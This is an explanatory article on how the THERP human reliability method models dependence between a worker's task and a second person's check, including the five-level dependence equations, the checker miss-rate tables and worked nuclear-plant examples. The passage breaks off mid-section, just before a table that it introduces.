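# Dependence between successive human checks in human reliability analysis

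## What does it mean for two human checks to be dependent?

In power plants, hospitals and weapons depots, a second person often checks the first person's work. Suppose a worker errs once in 100 tasks and a checker misses one error in 10. Over 10,000 tasks, the worker makes 100 errors and the checker misses 10 of them, so multiplying the two rates gives an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This calculation is valid only if the checker is as likely to miss this worker's errors as any others. If both learned the job from the same mistaken instructor, or if the checker trusts this worker and looks less carefully, the checker may miss 30 or 50 of the 100 errors, which is three or five times the calculated number.

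Engineers call two tasks dependent when failure or success on one changes the probability of failure on the other. The concept belongs to human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to make errors in a system, for use in a risk calculation. The best-known HRA method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the psychologist Alan Swain and his colleagues developed at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, judged that it was still the most widely used method half a century after Swain introduced it.

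### Basic, conditional and joint error probability

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft edition of the THERP manual, distinguishes three probabilities. The basic error probability is the chance that a person fails a task when no other task affects it. The conditional error probability is the chance that a person fails a task given that the preceding task has failed. The joint error probability is the chance that both the first task and the check on it fail, and this is usually the number a risk analyst wants. Ideally, analysts calculate each probability by dividing the number of errors of a given type by the number of opportunities to make them.

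One rule connects the three:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A is the worker's error and B is the checker's failure to catch it. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on a simplified descendant of THERP, note that when the events are dependent, the joint probability does not equal P(A) × P(B). It always equals P(A) × P(B|A), and an analyst makes an error by using the checker's basic probability of failure in place of the conditional one. If the worker errs with probability 0.01, the joint probability is 0.001 when the conditional probability is 0.1, 0.005 when it is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 1, because the checker then catches none of the worker's errors.

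A checker's miss rate can be measured only when there are errors to miss, so the "one in 10" has to come from some other set of errors, such as those made by many different workers or those a supervisor planted as a test. Dependence is the difference between the checker's miss rate on those errors and the miss rate on the errors this worker actually makes.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the range of dependence with a technician who calibrates two dissimilar gauges one after the other, with a basic error probability of 0.05 on each. Under zero dependence, the chance of failing on the second gauge is 0.05 whatever happened on the first. Under complete dependence, it is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. In an intermediate case, it might be 0.20 after a failure and about 0.04 after a success. The overall error rate on the second gauge stays at about 0.05 in all three cases, so the dependence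 could not be detected from a record of that gauge alone. But the chance of getting both gauges wrong is 0.0025 under zero dependence, 0.01 in the intermediate case and 0.05 under complete dependence.

Swain and Guttmann write that the best way to find the conditional probability is to measure it. If Person B checks Person A's work, the analyst would need A's failure rate and B's failure rates when A has failed and when A has not. These data seldom exist. More often the analyst knows how accurately A does the task but not how accurately B checks it, so the analyst uses A's error rate for B and adjusts it for the judged dependence. Without an adjustment, the joint probability that both fail is the square of A's error rate, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual".

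### How a check enters a plant risk model

Analysts use these numbers in probabilistic risk assessment, where they combine the failure probabilities of pumps, valves, power supplies and people to estimate how often a plant will reach a dangerous state. The probabilities for hardware usually come from engineering knowledge. HRA provides the probabilities of human failure events, which are failed human actions as represented in the plant model. Most of these events involve many smaller steps. Boring puts typical error probabilities for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Analysts enter human failures into the model in the same way as mechanical faults. For example, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 includes the possibility that an operator forgets to reopen a valve after the monthly flush of an emergency cooling line. That lapse, or any one of three mechanical failures, would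 keep the line from delivering enough water.

To work out a human failure event that includes a check, THERP analysts draw an event tree. The tree starts from the first task and runs forward in time. At each task it splits into two branches, correct and incorrect, whose probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, and every branch after the first carries a conditional probability. (A fault tree, the other standard diagram in risk assessment, runs the opposite way, from a failure back to its possible causes.) For the worker and checker the tree has three paths that matter, if one ignores the checker who "corrects" work that was right:

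| Path | Checker misses 1 in 10 of this worker's errors | Checker misses 1 in 2 of this worker's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker correct | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Worker errs, checker catches it | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Worker errs, checker misses it | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Swain and Guttmann warn that an analyst who "naively" assumes independence can badly underestimate the human share of risk. In their example, an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and the system works if either one is open. The basic probability of forgetting such a valve is 0.01, so if the two errors were independent, the probability of forgetting both would be 1 in 10,000. But the valves stand side by side, and an operator who forgets one is, by assumption, certain to forget the other. The correct probability is therefore 1 in 100, the same as for a single valve, so the second valve gives no extra protection against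 forgetting.

That case involves one person, but the 1983 edition of the handbook, which Whaley and Kelly quote, defines dependence to cover tasks done by the same person or by different people. The arithmetic is the same for both.

The size of the tasks matters. THERP analysts work at the scale of pressing a button or turning a switch. Whaley and Kelly observe that dependence is the rule at that scale, and the analyst has to justify independence. They argue for presuming independence between whole human failure events, which each include many steps. They see little reason to link two such events unless the same misunderstanding of the situation persists through both. A second person's check of one valve's position is much closer to a single THERP task than to a whole human failure event.

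### Direct dependence and common influences

Two tasks can become dependent in two ways. One is direct dependence, in which the outcome of the first task changes the conditions of the second. In Swain and Guttmann's examples, a failure sets off an audible signal that makes the person take more care over the next task, causes extreme anxiety that makes another failure more likely, or leaves the next task physically harder to do. The obvious example in checking is a checker who sees that the worker has initialed a step and then only glances at it, although it needs an inspection.

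The other route to dependence is a common influence, which acts on both tasks without either task affecting the other. Stress, skill level and emotional state can all do this, as can perceptual set, the tendency to see what one expects to see. Two people who follow the same badly written procedure can make the same mistake even if they work in separate rooms.

When a common influence affects both people, multiplying their average error rates can underestimate how often both fail. In an invented example, half of all shifts are calm and half are rushed. The worker's error rate is 0.002 on calm shifts and 0.018 on rushed ones, and the checker misses 2% of errors on calm shifts and 18% on rushed ones. These rates average to 0.01 and 0.1, as in the opening example. If the worker and checker are independent within each shift, the probability that both fail is 0.00004 on calm shifts and 0.00324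 on rushed ones. The average is 0.00164, which is 64% more than the product of the two average rates. The difference arises because the worker makes more errors on the same shifts when the checker misses more of them, even though neither person influences the other.

An analyst can deal with this by treating rushed shifts separately and raising both people's error rates for them. Their errors within a shift are then independent, at least in the example. In HRA, conditions such as time pressure, training and stress are called performance shaping factors, and analysts routinely adjust for them. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the average rates and raise the conditional probability. Doing both would count the same influence twice, which is why Whaley and Kelly advise that an analyst may leave out the dependence adjustment where the shaping factors already account for the cause of the dependence.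 Swain and Guttmann add that high stress may strengthen the interaction between the tasks as well as affecting each task separately.

Swain and Guttmann distinguish direct from common-cause dependence but say they do not find the distinction very useful. When a pipe carrying caustic liquid bursts and damages the pipe next to it, the first failure physically causes the second. Human errors seldom work this way, because an error on one task generally affects the next through the person's own perception of it and reaction to it. In one sense, then, "almost all dependence is common cause". In practice, Swain and Guttmann judge the relevant conditions and assign one overall level of dependence. This seems right for calculation, since the joint probability depends only on the size of P(B given A), not on its source. But the source matters a good deal to anyone trying to reduce dependence. Hiding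 the worker's initials from the checker removes a direct effect but does nothing about a bad procedure that both follow.

### Positive and negative dependence

Dependence can be positive or negative. Under positive dependence, failure on the first task makes failure on the second more likely, and success makes success more likely. Under negative dependence, failure on the first task makes success on the second more likely, and success makes failure more likely. For example, a person may take extra care after a mistake or grow careless after a success. Swain and Guttmann also mention rivalry between two people, where a checker who would enjoy catching a particular colleague's mistakes may search that colleague's work harder than anyone else's.

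They nevertheless model only positive dependence, because they consider cooperation the usual atmosphere in a nuclear plant and negative dependence therefore relatively rare. They offer no figures to support this judgement. It is plausible enough for a control-room crew, whose members know and trust one another, but an analyst would have to reassess it before applying it to, for example, an outside auditor who earns a reputation by finding faults.

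The arithmetic gives another reason for the choice, whatever the atmosphere. In the opening example, independence puts the joint probability at 0.001. The strongest possible negative dependence, a checker who never misses this worker's errors, would lower it to zero, so an analyst who overlooks negative dependence overstates the risk by at most 0.001. The strongest positive dependence would raise it to 0.01, so an analyst who overlooks positive dependence can understate the risk by 0.009, a factor of ten.

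### From weapons production to reactors

Sandia's staff began estimating the effect of human error on nuclear weapon systems in the early 1950s. Swain named the method at a Human Factors Society meeting in November 1962. According to Boring, Swain and his colleagues collected human error data through the 1960s, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, gives an early hypothetical example of a radio operator who reads five-digit numbers to pilots and gets one wrong with a probability of 0.002. If a second operator monitors the first, squaring the error rate would give a 4 in a million chance that an error is made and missed. Swain rejected this calculation because a monitor "consciously or unconsciously assumes" that the work is right. He gave the monitor a 0.15 chance of missing an error, which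 makes the joint probability 0.0003, or 75 times the squared figure. He took the 0.15 from an average over studies of inspectors on industrial assembly lines and called it a gross estimate. Strictly, it measures how badly inspectors do when errors are rare, not how much worse they do with a colleague's errors than with a stranger's. Swain's correction was large and in the right direction, but it did not separate the two effects.

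The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) brought the method into nuclear power in 1975, with Swain and Guttmann as its human reliability analysts. Its term for dependence was "coupling". For the valve on the emergency cooling line, they multiplied the operator's chance of forgetting it by a single factor for the inspection. This factor covered an inspection that never took place, an inspector who failed to notice, and the dependence between inspector and operator. Elsewhere they used a formula. For moderate dependence, they took the geometric mean of the joint probabilities under zero and complete dependence (the square root of their product). For the two neighbouring valves, those probabilities were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which gives 1 in 1,000. For high dependence, they took the geometric mean of the moderate and complete values.

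In their October 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann replaced this formula with a five-level scale, from zero to complete dependence. They considered the scale easier to understand in practical terms and expected it to give somewhat higher failure estimates. The final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in August 1983.

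## How does the THERP handbook turn dependence into a number?

Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as a continuum and mark five points on it: zero (ZD), low (LD), moderate (MD), high (HD) and complete (CD). For each level they give an equation that turns N, the basic error probability of the second task, into a conditional error probability. The analyst judges which level fits the situation and puts N into that level's equation.

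### The five equations

In the table, N is the basic probability of failing the second task, and n = 1 − N is the basic probability of doing it correctly.

| Level | Degree of dependence (a) | Failure after a failure | Success after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0 | N | n |
| LD | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | (1 + 19n)/20 |
| MD | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | (1 + 6n)/7 |
| HD | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | (1 + n)/2 |
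| CD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The failure equations are the same in both editions of the handbook. They appear in chapter 7 of the 1980 draft. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces them from the 1983 edition, where they are equations 10-14 to 10-18. The success equations, the guidelines for choosing a level and the worked examples that follow come from the 1980 draft.

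Yang and Park show that all five failure equations are versions of one formula:

conditional error probability = a + (1 − a)N

At low dependence, for instance, a is 1/20, so the formula becomes 1/20 + (19/20)N, or (1 + 19N)/20. This is a weighted average of N, which would be correct if the tasks were independent, and 1, which would be correct if the second task always failed when the first did. The success equations have the same form, with n in place of N.

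The formula works as if the second task had the same outcome as the first in a fraction a of cases, and the person did it independently in the rest. Suppose a checker with a basic error probability of 0.01 inspects 100 faulty pieces of work under high dependence. The checker passes 50 without really inspecting them and misses 1% of the other 50, so on average 50.5 errors get past, which matches the 0.505 given by the equation.

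In the same picture, the probability of failure after a success is (1 − a)N, because a copied success cannot be a failure. The probability of failure is therefore higher by a after a failure than after a success. In the intermediate version of the two-gauge example, the technician failed on the second gauge with probability 0.20 after a failure and about 0.04 after a success. The difference of 0.16 is slightly more than the value of a for moderate dependence, 0.14.

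The next table gives the results for three values of N. It assumes that both tasks have the same basic error probability.

| Level | N = 0.1: conditional | N = 0.1: joint | N = 0.01: conditional | N = 0.01: joint | N = 0.001: conditional | N = 0.001: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| LD | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.0595 | 0.000595 | 0.051 | 0.000051 |
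| MD | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 0.151 | 0.00151 | 0.144 | 0.000144 |
| HD | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.505 | 0.00505 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 |
| CD | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |

When N is 0.01 or lower, the conditional probabilities at the three middle levels hardly depend on N. Swain and Guttmann intended this and suggest that analysts use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 in such cases.

An analyst may raise or lower the figure from the handbook's tables before using it as N in the equation. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the 1983 edition, puts this adjustment, which accounts for performance shaping factors, before the dependence step.

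### The most that a second check can achieve

The conditional error probability is never below a, so a second check can reduce the probability of an uncaught error by at most a factor of 1/a, however good the checker is. This limit is 20 at low, 7 at moderate and 2 at high dependence.

Suppose a worker errs with probability 0.01, and a plant replaces a checker who misses 1 error in 10 with one who misses 1 in 1,000. Under zero dependence, the joint probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, a hundredfold improvement. Under low dependence, it falls from 0.00145 to 0.00051, less than threefold. Under high dependence, it falls only from 0.0055 to 0.0050. A plant with high dependence would gain much more from making the check less dependent. With a checker whose basic error probability is 0.01, going from high to low dependence cuts the joint probability by a factor of 8.5.

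The limits also explain the uneven spacing of the levels. If both people have a basic error probability of 0.001, moving from zero to low dependence multiplies the joint probability by about 50, while moving from high to complete dependence only doubles it. Because that last step is so small, Swain and Guttmann put no level between high and complete. They saw the large first step as an advantage because they had little confidence in very low estimates of human error. For two tasks with a basic error probability of 0.003 each, zero dependence gives a joint probability of 0.000009, which they considered unbelievable for most human actions. Low dependence gives about 0.00016, which they found more realistic.

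The factors of 20, 7 and 2 come from the weights that Swain and Guttmann chose, and Yang and Park note that those weights have no documented technical basis. An analyst who chooses high dependence has already assumed that a second check reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of two, so the result is not evidence for that limit.

The order of the tasks also matters. Suppose two tasks have basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, and the analyst assigns high dependence. The joint probability is 0.005 if the less reliable task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. Swain and Guttmann report this tenfold difference without treating it as a defect, but it is hard to reconcile with probability theory. If the second task fails only once in 1,000 attempts overall, it cannot also fail in half of the cases where the first task fails, because those cases alone would produce 5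 failures in 1,000. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) examines the differences between dependence as practised in HRA and the full range of dependence that probability theory allows.

The handbook avoids an outright contradiction because N describes a task considered alone, and the overall failure rate in service can be higher. But service records give the overall rate, so an analyst who uses that rate as N in the equation can get impossible results. Swain and Guttmann say the basic error probabilities in a typical dependence problem are equal or differ by less than a factor of three, so the problem is usually small.

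### How the scale replaced the geometric mean

Swain and Guttmann considered two other ways to divide the continuum before they settled on the weights. One was a logarithmic scale, on which the conditional error probability is N to the power of 3/4 at low dependence, 1/2 at moderate dependence and 1/4 at high dependence. For two tasks with N = 0.003, low dependence then gives a conditional probability of 0.013 and a joint probability of 0.00004. They rejected this as unrealistically low.

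The other, an evenly spaced linear scale with weights of about 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, had the opposite fault. For two tasks with N = 0.01, the joint probability jumps from 0.0001 at zero dependence to about 0.0025 at low dependence, and Swain and Guttmann thought a 25-fold difference was much too large for neighbouring levels. They kept the linear form but lowered the weights to roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from N to 1, which makes the jump from zero to low dependence sixfold. They chose these values to give believable answers for nuclear plant tasks and called them interim in the 1980 draft.

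The geometric-mean model from the Reactor Safety Study is a relative of the logarithmic scale. If the first task fails with probability P, the joint probabilities under zero and complete dependence are P × N and P. Their geometric mean is P × √N, so the conditional probability at moderate dependence is the square root of N. At high dependence it is the fourth root of N. The older model had no low level. For two tasks with N = 0.01, the models compare as follows:

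| Level | Geometric mean: conditional | Geometric mean: joint | 1980 scale: conditional | 1980 scale: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| LD | none | none | 0.0595 | 0.000595 |
| MD | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.151 | 0.00151 |
| HD | 0.316 | 0.00316 | 0.505 | 0.00505 |
| CD | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The newer scale gives joint probabilities about 1.5 times as high at moderate dependence and 1.6 times as high at high dependence. Swain and Guttmann expected it to give higher estimates, but it does so only for reliable people, with N below about 0.03 at moderate dependence and below about 0.09 at high dependence. For N = 0.1, the geometric mean gives the higher figure at both levels.

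The more important difference is that the geometric mean has no lower limit. With it, under moderate dependence, a checker who is 100 times more reliable always makes the joint probability 10 times lower. For N = 0.001 at moderate dependence, the older geometric-mean model gives a conditional probability of 0.03, while the newer linear one gives 0.14. The linear scale of 1980 therefore brought into the handbook's arithmetic a limit on how much a second check can help, however skilled the checker.

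### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann consider it relatively easy to decide whether zero or complete dependence applies. For the three levels in between, they give only general guidelines. The analyst should start with the effect of the immediately preceding task and expect the level to change during a long procedure.

Closeness in time and space raises the level of dependence. An operator who uses two neighbouring controls within a few seconds is more likely to get both wrong than one who uses controls at opposite ends of the plant on different days. Similarity between people also raises it, and Swain and Guttmann mention status, training, responsibility and "many social and psychological factors".

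Functional relatedness often determines the level of dependence. Two items are most closely related when the operator regards them as a single unit, whatever the engineering drawings show. In some plants, for example, a pair of switches controls two valves with the same function, and the operator turns both at once, one with each hand. An operator who remembers one switch will remember the other, so Swain and Guttmann assign complete dependence for errors of omission, in which a person leaves out a task or a step.

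The analyst judges dependence separately for errors of commission, in which the person does the step but does it wrongly. Complete dependence is still reasonable if both switches turn clockwise to open their valves, but probably not if one turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Similarly, when a written procedure covers a group of hand-operated valves in one step, the analyst normally assumes complete dependence for omissions, unless some valves should be open and others closed.

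The draft describes each level in words:

- **Zero dependence** applies when the quality of one action has no effect on the next. Swain and Guttmann call full independence unusual but often assume it for separate steps in a written procedure, provided that the operator has begun the task and is using the instructions. They also assume it for misreadings of two similar instruments in different parts of a control panel. They drop the assumption if the meters are side by side, the pointers normally line up and plant policy is to read both together.
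- **Low dependence** is for cases where the link is clearly greater than zero but not much greater. It is also a safeguard against influences that the analyst has not foreseen, for instance when nobody has made a detailed task analysis.
- **Moderate dependence** is for cases that neither the low nor the high level suits.
- **High dependence** means that performance on one task very substantially affects performance on the next, although a second failure is not inevitable.
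- **Complete dependence** is common between two actions by one person. Swain and Guttmann call it unusual between two people, but not as unusual as zero dependence.

The description of moderate dependence is almost circular, and two analysts who disagree about a middle level will find little in the text to help them decide. For N = 0.01, choosing moderate rather than low dependence multiplies the joint probability by 2.5, and choosing high rather than moderate multiplies it by 3.3.

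Swain and Guttmann tell analysts who hesitate between two levels to take the higher one. This is always the cautious choice for a check, because harm requires both people to fail, but it is not cautious when every task has to succeed. In their example, three tasks have basic error probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. If one success is enough, going from low to high dependence raises the probability of failure from 0.000006 to about 0.0003. If all three must succeed, the same change lowers it from 0.06 to 0.036, because successes become more likely to occur together.

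Later researchers question whether shared features are enough to establish dependence. Whaley and Kelly also consider time, location and crew when assessing whole human failure events, but they want to know why the first error happened. A misunderstanding makes further errors likely until new information corrects it, but a slip by an operator who understands the situation does not. Kichline, Xing and Chang observe in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* that existing models base the level of dependence on features that two events share, such as personnel or location. Their employer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has since developed a different model that draws on behavioural and cognitive science.

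### The income-tax example

To show how the levels differ, Swain and Guttmann use the preparation of a US tax return. Suppose a man gives a tax firm records that contain a wrong but believable expense. The firm cannot detect the error, so its work is completely dependent on his. If he also prepares his own return separately, there is zero dependence between his mistakes in arithmetic or interpretation and the firm's. The level of dependence between the same two parties therefore varies with the kind of error.

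Now suppose he does the return alone and checks his own arithmetic. If he adds each column from top to bottom, as he did the first time, Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence. If he adds from bottom to top, they assign low dependence. They do not assign zero dependence, because some causes of error remain. For example, he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8, which he is likely to misread whichever way he adds.

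If someone waits 24 hours and redoes a calculation without looking at the first attempt, the THERP handbook assumes zero dependence between the two attempts for arithmetic. By then he has forgotten the calculations and no longer relies on his own handwriting. This reasoning applies only to the work he redoes. An ambiguous digit on a receipt could mislead him on both days.

Assume a basic error probability of 0.01 for each calculation, a figure that is not in the handbook. Out of 1,000 arithmetic errors, he would miss about 505 if he repeated the sum in the same direction, 60 if he reversed the direction and 10 if he started again the next day.

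None of this helps with errors of interpretation. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably read it the same way on both days, so Swain and Guttmann assign high or complete dependence however long he waits. The example has no case of moderate dependence.

### Distrust of very low results

In their last guideline, Swain and Guttmann tell the analyst to reconsider the level of dependence when the joint probability comes out very low. They set one threshold for a check by a second person and another for two related tasks by the same person, and regard any result below the relevant threshold as suspect.

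A three-task example in the draft shows how easily such results arise. The basic error probabilities are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, which multiply to 0.000000015, or 15 in a billion. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the second and third, the conditional probabilities become 0.053 and 0.5025, and the joint probability is about 0.000027. Assuming independence therefore made the result almost 1,800 times too low. Swain and Guttmann add that a suspiciously low result may also come from basic probabilities that are too low. A very good design can legitimately produce a low result, but they think scepticism is usually right.

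The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later recommended, in its guide to good practice, NUREG-1792, that the combined probability of all the human failure events in an accident sequence should not be below about 0.00001 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The reason was that unmodelled events, "even a heart attack", could make all the required actions fail (quoted in Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*). Presley and colleagues think the Commission may have meant this minimum as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but many analysts have read it as an absolute limit. Some later guidance lowers it to 0.000001.

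The minimum can distort a risk model when it is used as an absolute limit. Presley and colleagues describe two combinations of human failures, each raised to 0.00001. The model adds them to get 0.00002, but if the minimum represents the chance of a heart attack that would cause both, the correct total is 0.00001. A uniform minimum also makes a scenario with two or three opportunities for recovery look as risky as one with four or five. The five-level scale avoids this second problem because each extra task still lowers the joint probability, though by a limited amount. The right minimum is a matter of judgement. According to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the electric power industry's research institute, there is no objective answer or consensus on how much credit operator actions should receive.

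### More than two tasks

For a sequence of three or more tasks, Swain and Guttmann assume that each task directly affects only the next one. The probability of failing on task C after failing on task B is then the same whether the person succeeded or failed on task A. They acknowledge that this assumption is not entirely valid, but argue that the preceding task generally has the most influence and that the basic error probabilities are too uncertain to justify anything more exact.

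With this simplification, an analyst can miss a common influence. In an invented case, one technician in 100 has learned the wrong procedure and sets every valve wrongly, while the others set 1 valve in 100 wrongly. A technician who gets the first valve wrong has a 51% chance of getting the second wrong, almost exactly the figure that high dependence gives. A technician who gets both wrong has very probably learned the wrong procedure, and so has a 99% chance of getting the third wrong. An analyst who assigns high dependence at each step would use about 50% for the third valve too. The calculated probability of three errors would then be 0.005, half the true figure of 0.01. Each further valve would halve the calculated figure again, but the true figure would stay at 0.01. The same kind of underestimate can occur when a plant adds a third or fourth checker who relies on the same faulty document.

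### A case outside the scale

Swain and Guttmann treat the five levels as optional. When nobody has measured the conditional probabilities, they often estimate them directly from the nature of the tasks. They advise the analyst to use whichever estimate deserves the most confidence.

The THERP handbook uses an example from the Reactor Safety Study. A technician checks the calibration of three setpoints, the values at which instruments trigger an action. The technician first sets up test equipment, and the probability of setting it up wrongly is 0.01. If this happens, all three setpoints will appear to need adjustment, and each adjustment will make a correct setpoint wrong. Harm can result only if the technician adjusts all three.

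The analysts reasoned through the job one step at a time. At the first setpoint, the technician sees that it needs adjustment and makes the change, so the probability of failing to notice the problem is 1. The analysts judged that if the second setpoint also needed adjustment, the technician would become suspicious 90% of the time, recheck the equipment and find the error, so the probability of failure at this step is 0.1. They assumed that a technician who had accepted two changes would also accept the third, so the last probability is 1. The joint probability is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001. If the setpoints had been independent, with a 0.01 chance of error on each, the probability of getting all three wrong would have been one in a million.

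The scale does not fit this case well, because the first wrong adjustment helps to reveal the underlying error. A second unexpected result in a row is evidence that something is wrong with the equipment. If the analysts had assigned high dependence between the first and second setpoints, with N = 0.01, they would have calculated a joint probability of 0.005, five times their direct estimate. Low dependence would have given 0.0006.

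In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann refine the estimate by separating small miscalibrations from large ones and assuming that setup errors are equally likely to produce either. They keep the earlier probabilities for small miscalibrations. A competent technician should become suspicious sooner when the miscalibration is large, so they put the chance of failing to do so at 0.1 for the first setpoint, 0.01 for the second and 1 for the third. The chance of failing to become suspicious at all three is then 0.001 after a large miscalibration, compared with 0.1 after a small one. Together the two paths give a joint probability of about 0.0005, half the original estimate, and small miscalibrations account for 99% of it. Swain and Guttmann leave out the chance that a suspicious technician rechecks the equipment and mistakenly concludes that nothing is wrong, because they judge it insignificant.

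## How much credit does the handbook give a second person?

The dependence equations need a basic error probability for the checker, which plants have seldom measured. The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook therefore includes a table of the probabilities that a checker will miss an error in several kinds of check. Swain and Guttmann call such checking human redundancy, a term that also covers people checking their own work. They generally give self-checking little or no credit and leave the analyst to judge each case, as in the income-tax example. The table covers only checks by a second person and assumes that this person can see the state of the equipment directly, without interpretation.

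### The checker table

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Hands-on check with special measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
| Check by a team member who reads out the steps to the worker | 0.5 (high dependence) | none given |
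| Second checker of a routine task | 0.5 (high dependence) | none given |
| Third or later checker of a routine task | no credit | none given |

The upper bound of 0.5 for the hands-on check is probably a misprint for 0.05, which accompanies the value 0.01 elsewhere in the draft.

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They began with the 0.10 that the Reactor Safety Study used for checks of another person's work and found no data that justified changing it. They halved it for special checks, because someone who is asked to make an unusual check is likely to be more alert. They doubled it for routine checks without written materials, because oversights are then more likely. They expected the checker in a hands-on check, who does something active such as taking a measurement, to be almost as reliable as the original worker. The check by the person who reads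 out the steps gets so little credit because that role is passive.

The handbook's ranges are wide. If a worker errs once in 100 tasks, a routine check with a checklist leaves one uncaught error in 1,000 tasks, but with the range in the table this could be from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. Bell and Swain describe the ranges as approximate 5th to 95th percentiles across all the situations in which people might do the task. They add that these come from judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

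The final 1983 edition has its own checker table. Bell and Swain's procedure follows that edition and takes from the table a 0.05 chance that an inspection misses an error. The draft gives the same figure for a special check. Swain and Guttmann issued the draft for "interim use and comment", so an analyst who needs the other values should take them from the final edition.

### Evidence from factory inspectors

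The draft's figures are based on studies of industrial inspectors and on Swain and Guttmann's experience in weapons production. The inspectors in the studies found between 30% and 90% of the defects. They did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when the inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several types of defect in each item. They did best when defects were more common, when they took a more active part in production, and when they had only one or a few well-defined defects to find.

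Swain and Guttmann argue that checks in a nuclear plant are usually less passive than inspection on an assembly line and that the checker generally knows what to look for. Both points favour a low miss rate. But errors in a plant are rare, and in the factory studies detection was poor when defects were rare. A miss rate of 0.10 matches the best result in those studies, and the rates of 0.05 for special checks and 0.01 for hands-on checks are lower than any of the results. Those two figures therefore depend more on their judgement about alertness and active involvement than on the inspection data.

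### Trust in the worker

Swain and Guttmann repeat Swain's point from 1963 that a checker tends to assume the work is right. They add that a checker who trusts the worker is likely to miss even an error that is clearly visible and needs no interpretation. But a checker may take extra care when the worker is a novice. They do not think an analyst can predict this in general, but they allow the lower figure of 0.05 where the analyst knows it happens.

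In another chapter of the draft, Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve. An operator forgets a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors trust the operator and seldom verify that the work was done. If the operator does forget, the supervisor has a 0.90 chance of still believing the valve is open. The remaining 0.10 is the chance that some other sign in the plant reveals the mistake, so it gives the supervisor no credit for checking.

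The joint probability is 0.001 × 0.90, or 0.0009, which Swain and Guttmann round back to 0.001. For a maintenance worker who has a 0.05 chance of failing to reopen a valve after a repair, they likewise round 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045, to 0.05. In both cases the supervisor adds nothing to the calculated reliability. They warn that without this caution, an analyst may conclude that supervisors catch most or all of their crews' critical errors.

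### Second and later checkers

Swain and Guttmann doubt that adding checkers does much to compensate for a weak check, because later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the task as "make-work". They assign high dependence between successive checkers and allow no credit for more than two on a routine task. If the worker errs with probability 0.01, the first checker reduces the probability of an undetected error to 0.001 and the second reduces it to 0.0005. Three independent checkers, each with a miss rate of 0.10, would reduce it to 0.00001, which is 50 times lower.

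The closest evidence the handbook cites is an experiment with experienced inspectors from an electronics assembly plant, which Harris and Chaney described in 1969. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more. Later inspections were much less effective, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing new.

If the 15% refers to all the defects, the first inspection left 55 of every 100 defects, the second left 40 and the third left 25. The second inspection missed 40 of the remaining 55, or 73%, compared with 55% for the first. With a basic error probability of 0.55, the THERP equations give 61% at moderate dependence and 78% at high dependence, so the 73% lies between them. Three independent inspections, each with a 55% miss rate, would have found about 83 of every 100 defects instead of 75.

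This pattern does not show that later inspectors lacked motivation, since the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. Some defects may have been harder to see than others, so the first inspection removed the easy ones and left the hard ones for the next. That would reduce the yield of each later round even if the inspectors knew nothing about one another. Swain and Guttmann expected motivation to be worse in ordinary plant work, which was one reason for their limit of two checkers. They had no direct studies of repeated checking in nuclear plants.

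The limit applies to routine tasks. The handbook makes an exception for abnormal circumstances that everyone recognises as important, and it covers walk-around inspections, in which an operator tours the plant to look for anything out of place, in a separate chapter.

### Does the 0.10 already include the checker's trust?

The draft does not state whether 0.10 is a basic or a conditional error probability. If it is the chance that a checker would miss an error in work by some unknown person, the analyst still has to raise it for dependence. If it is the chance that a checker misses a trusted colleague's error, then raising it counts the trust twice. For a worker with an error probability of 0.01, the results are:

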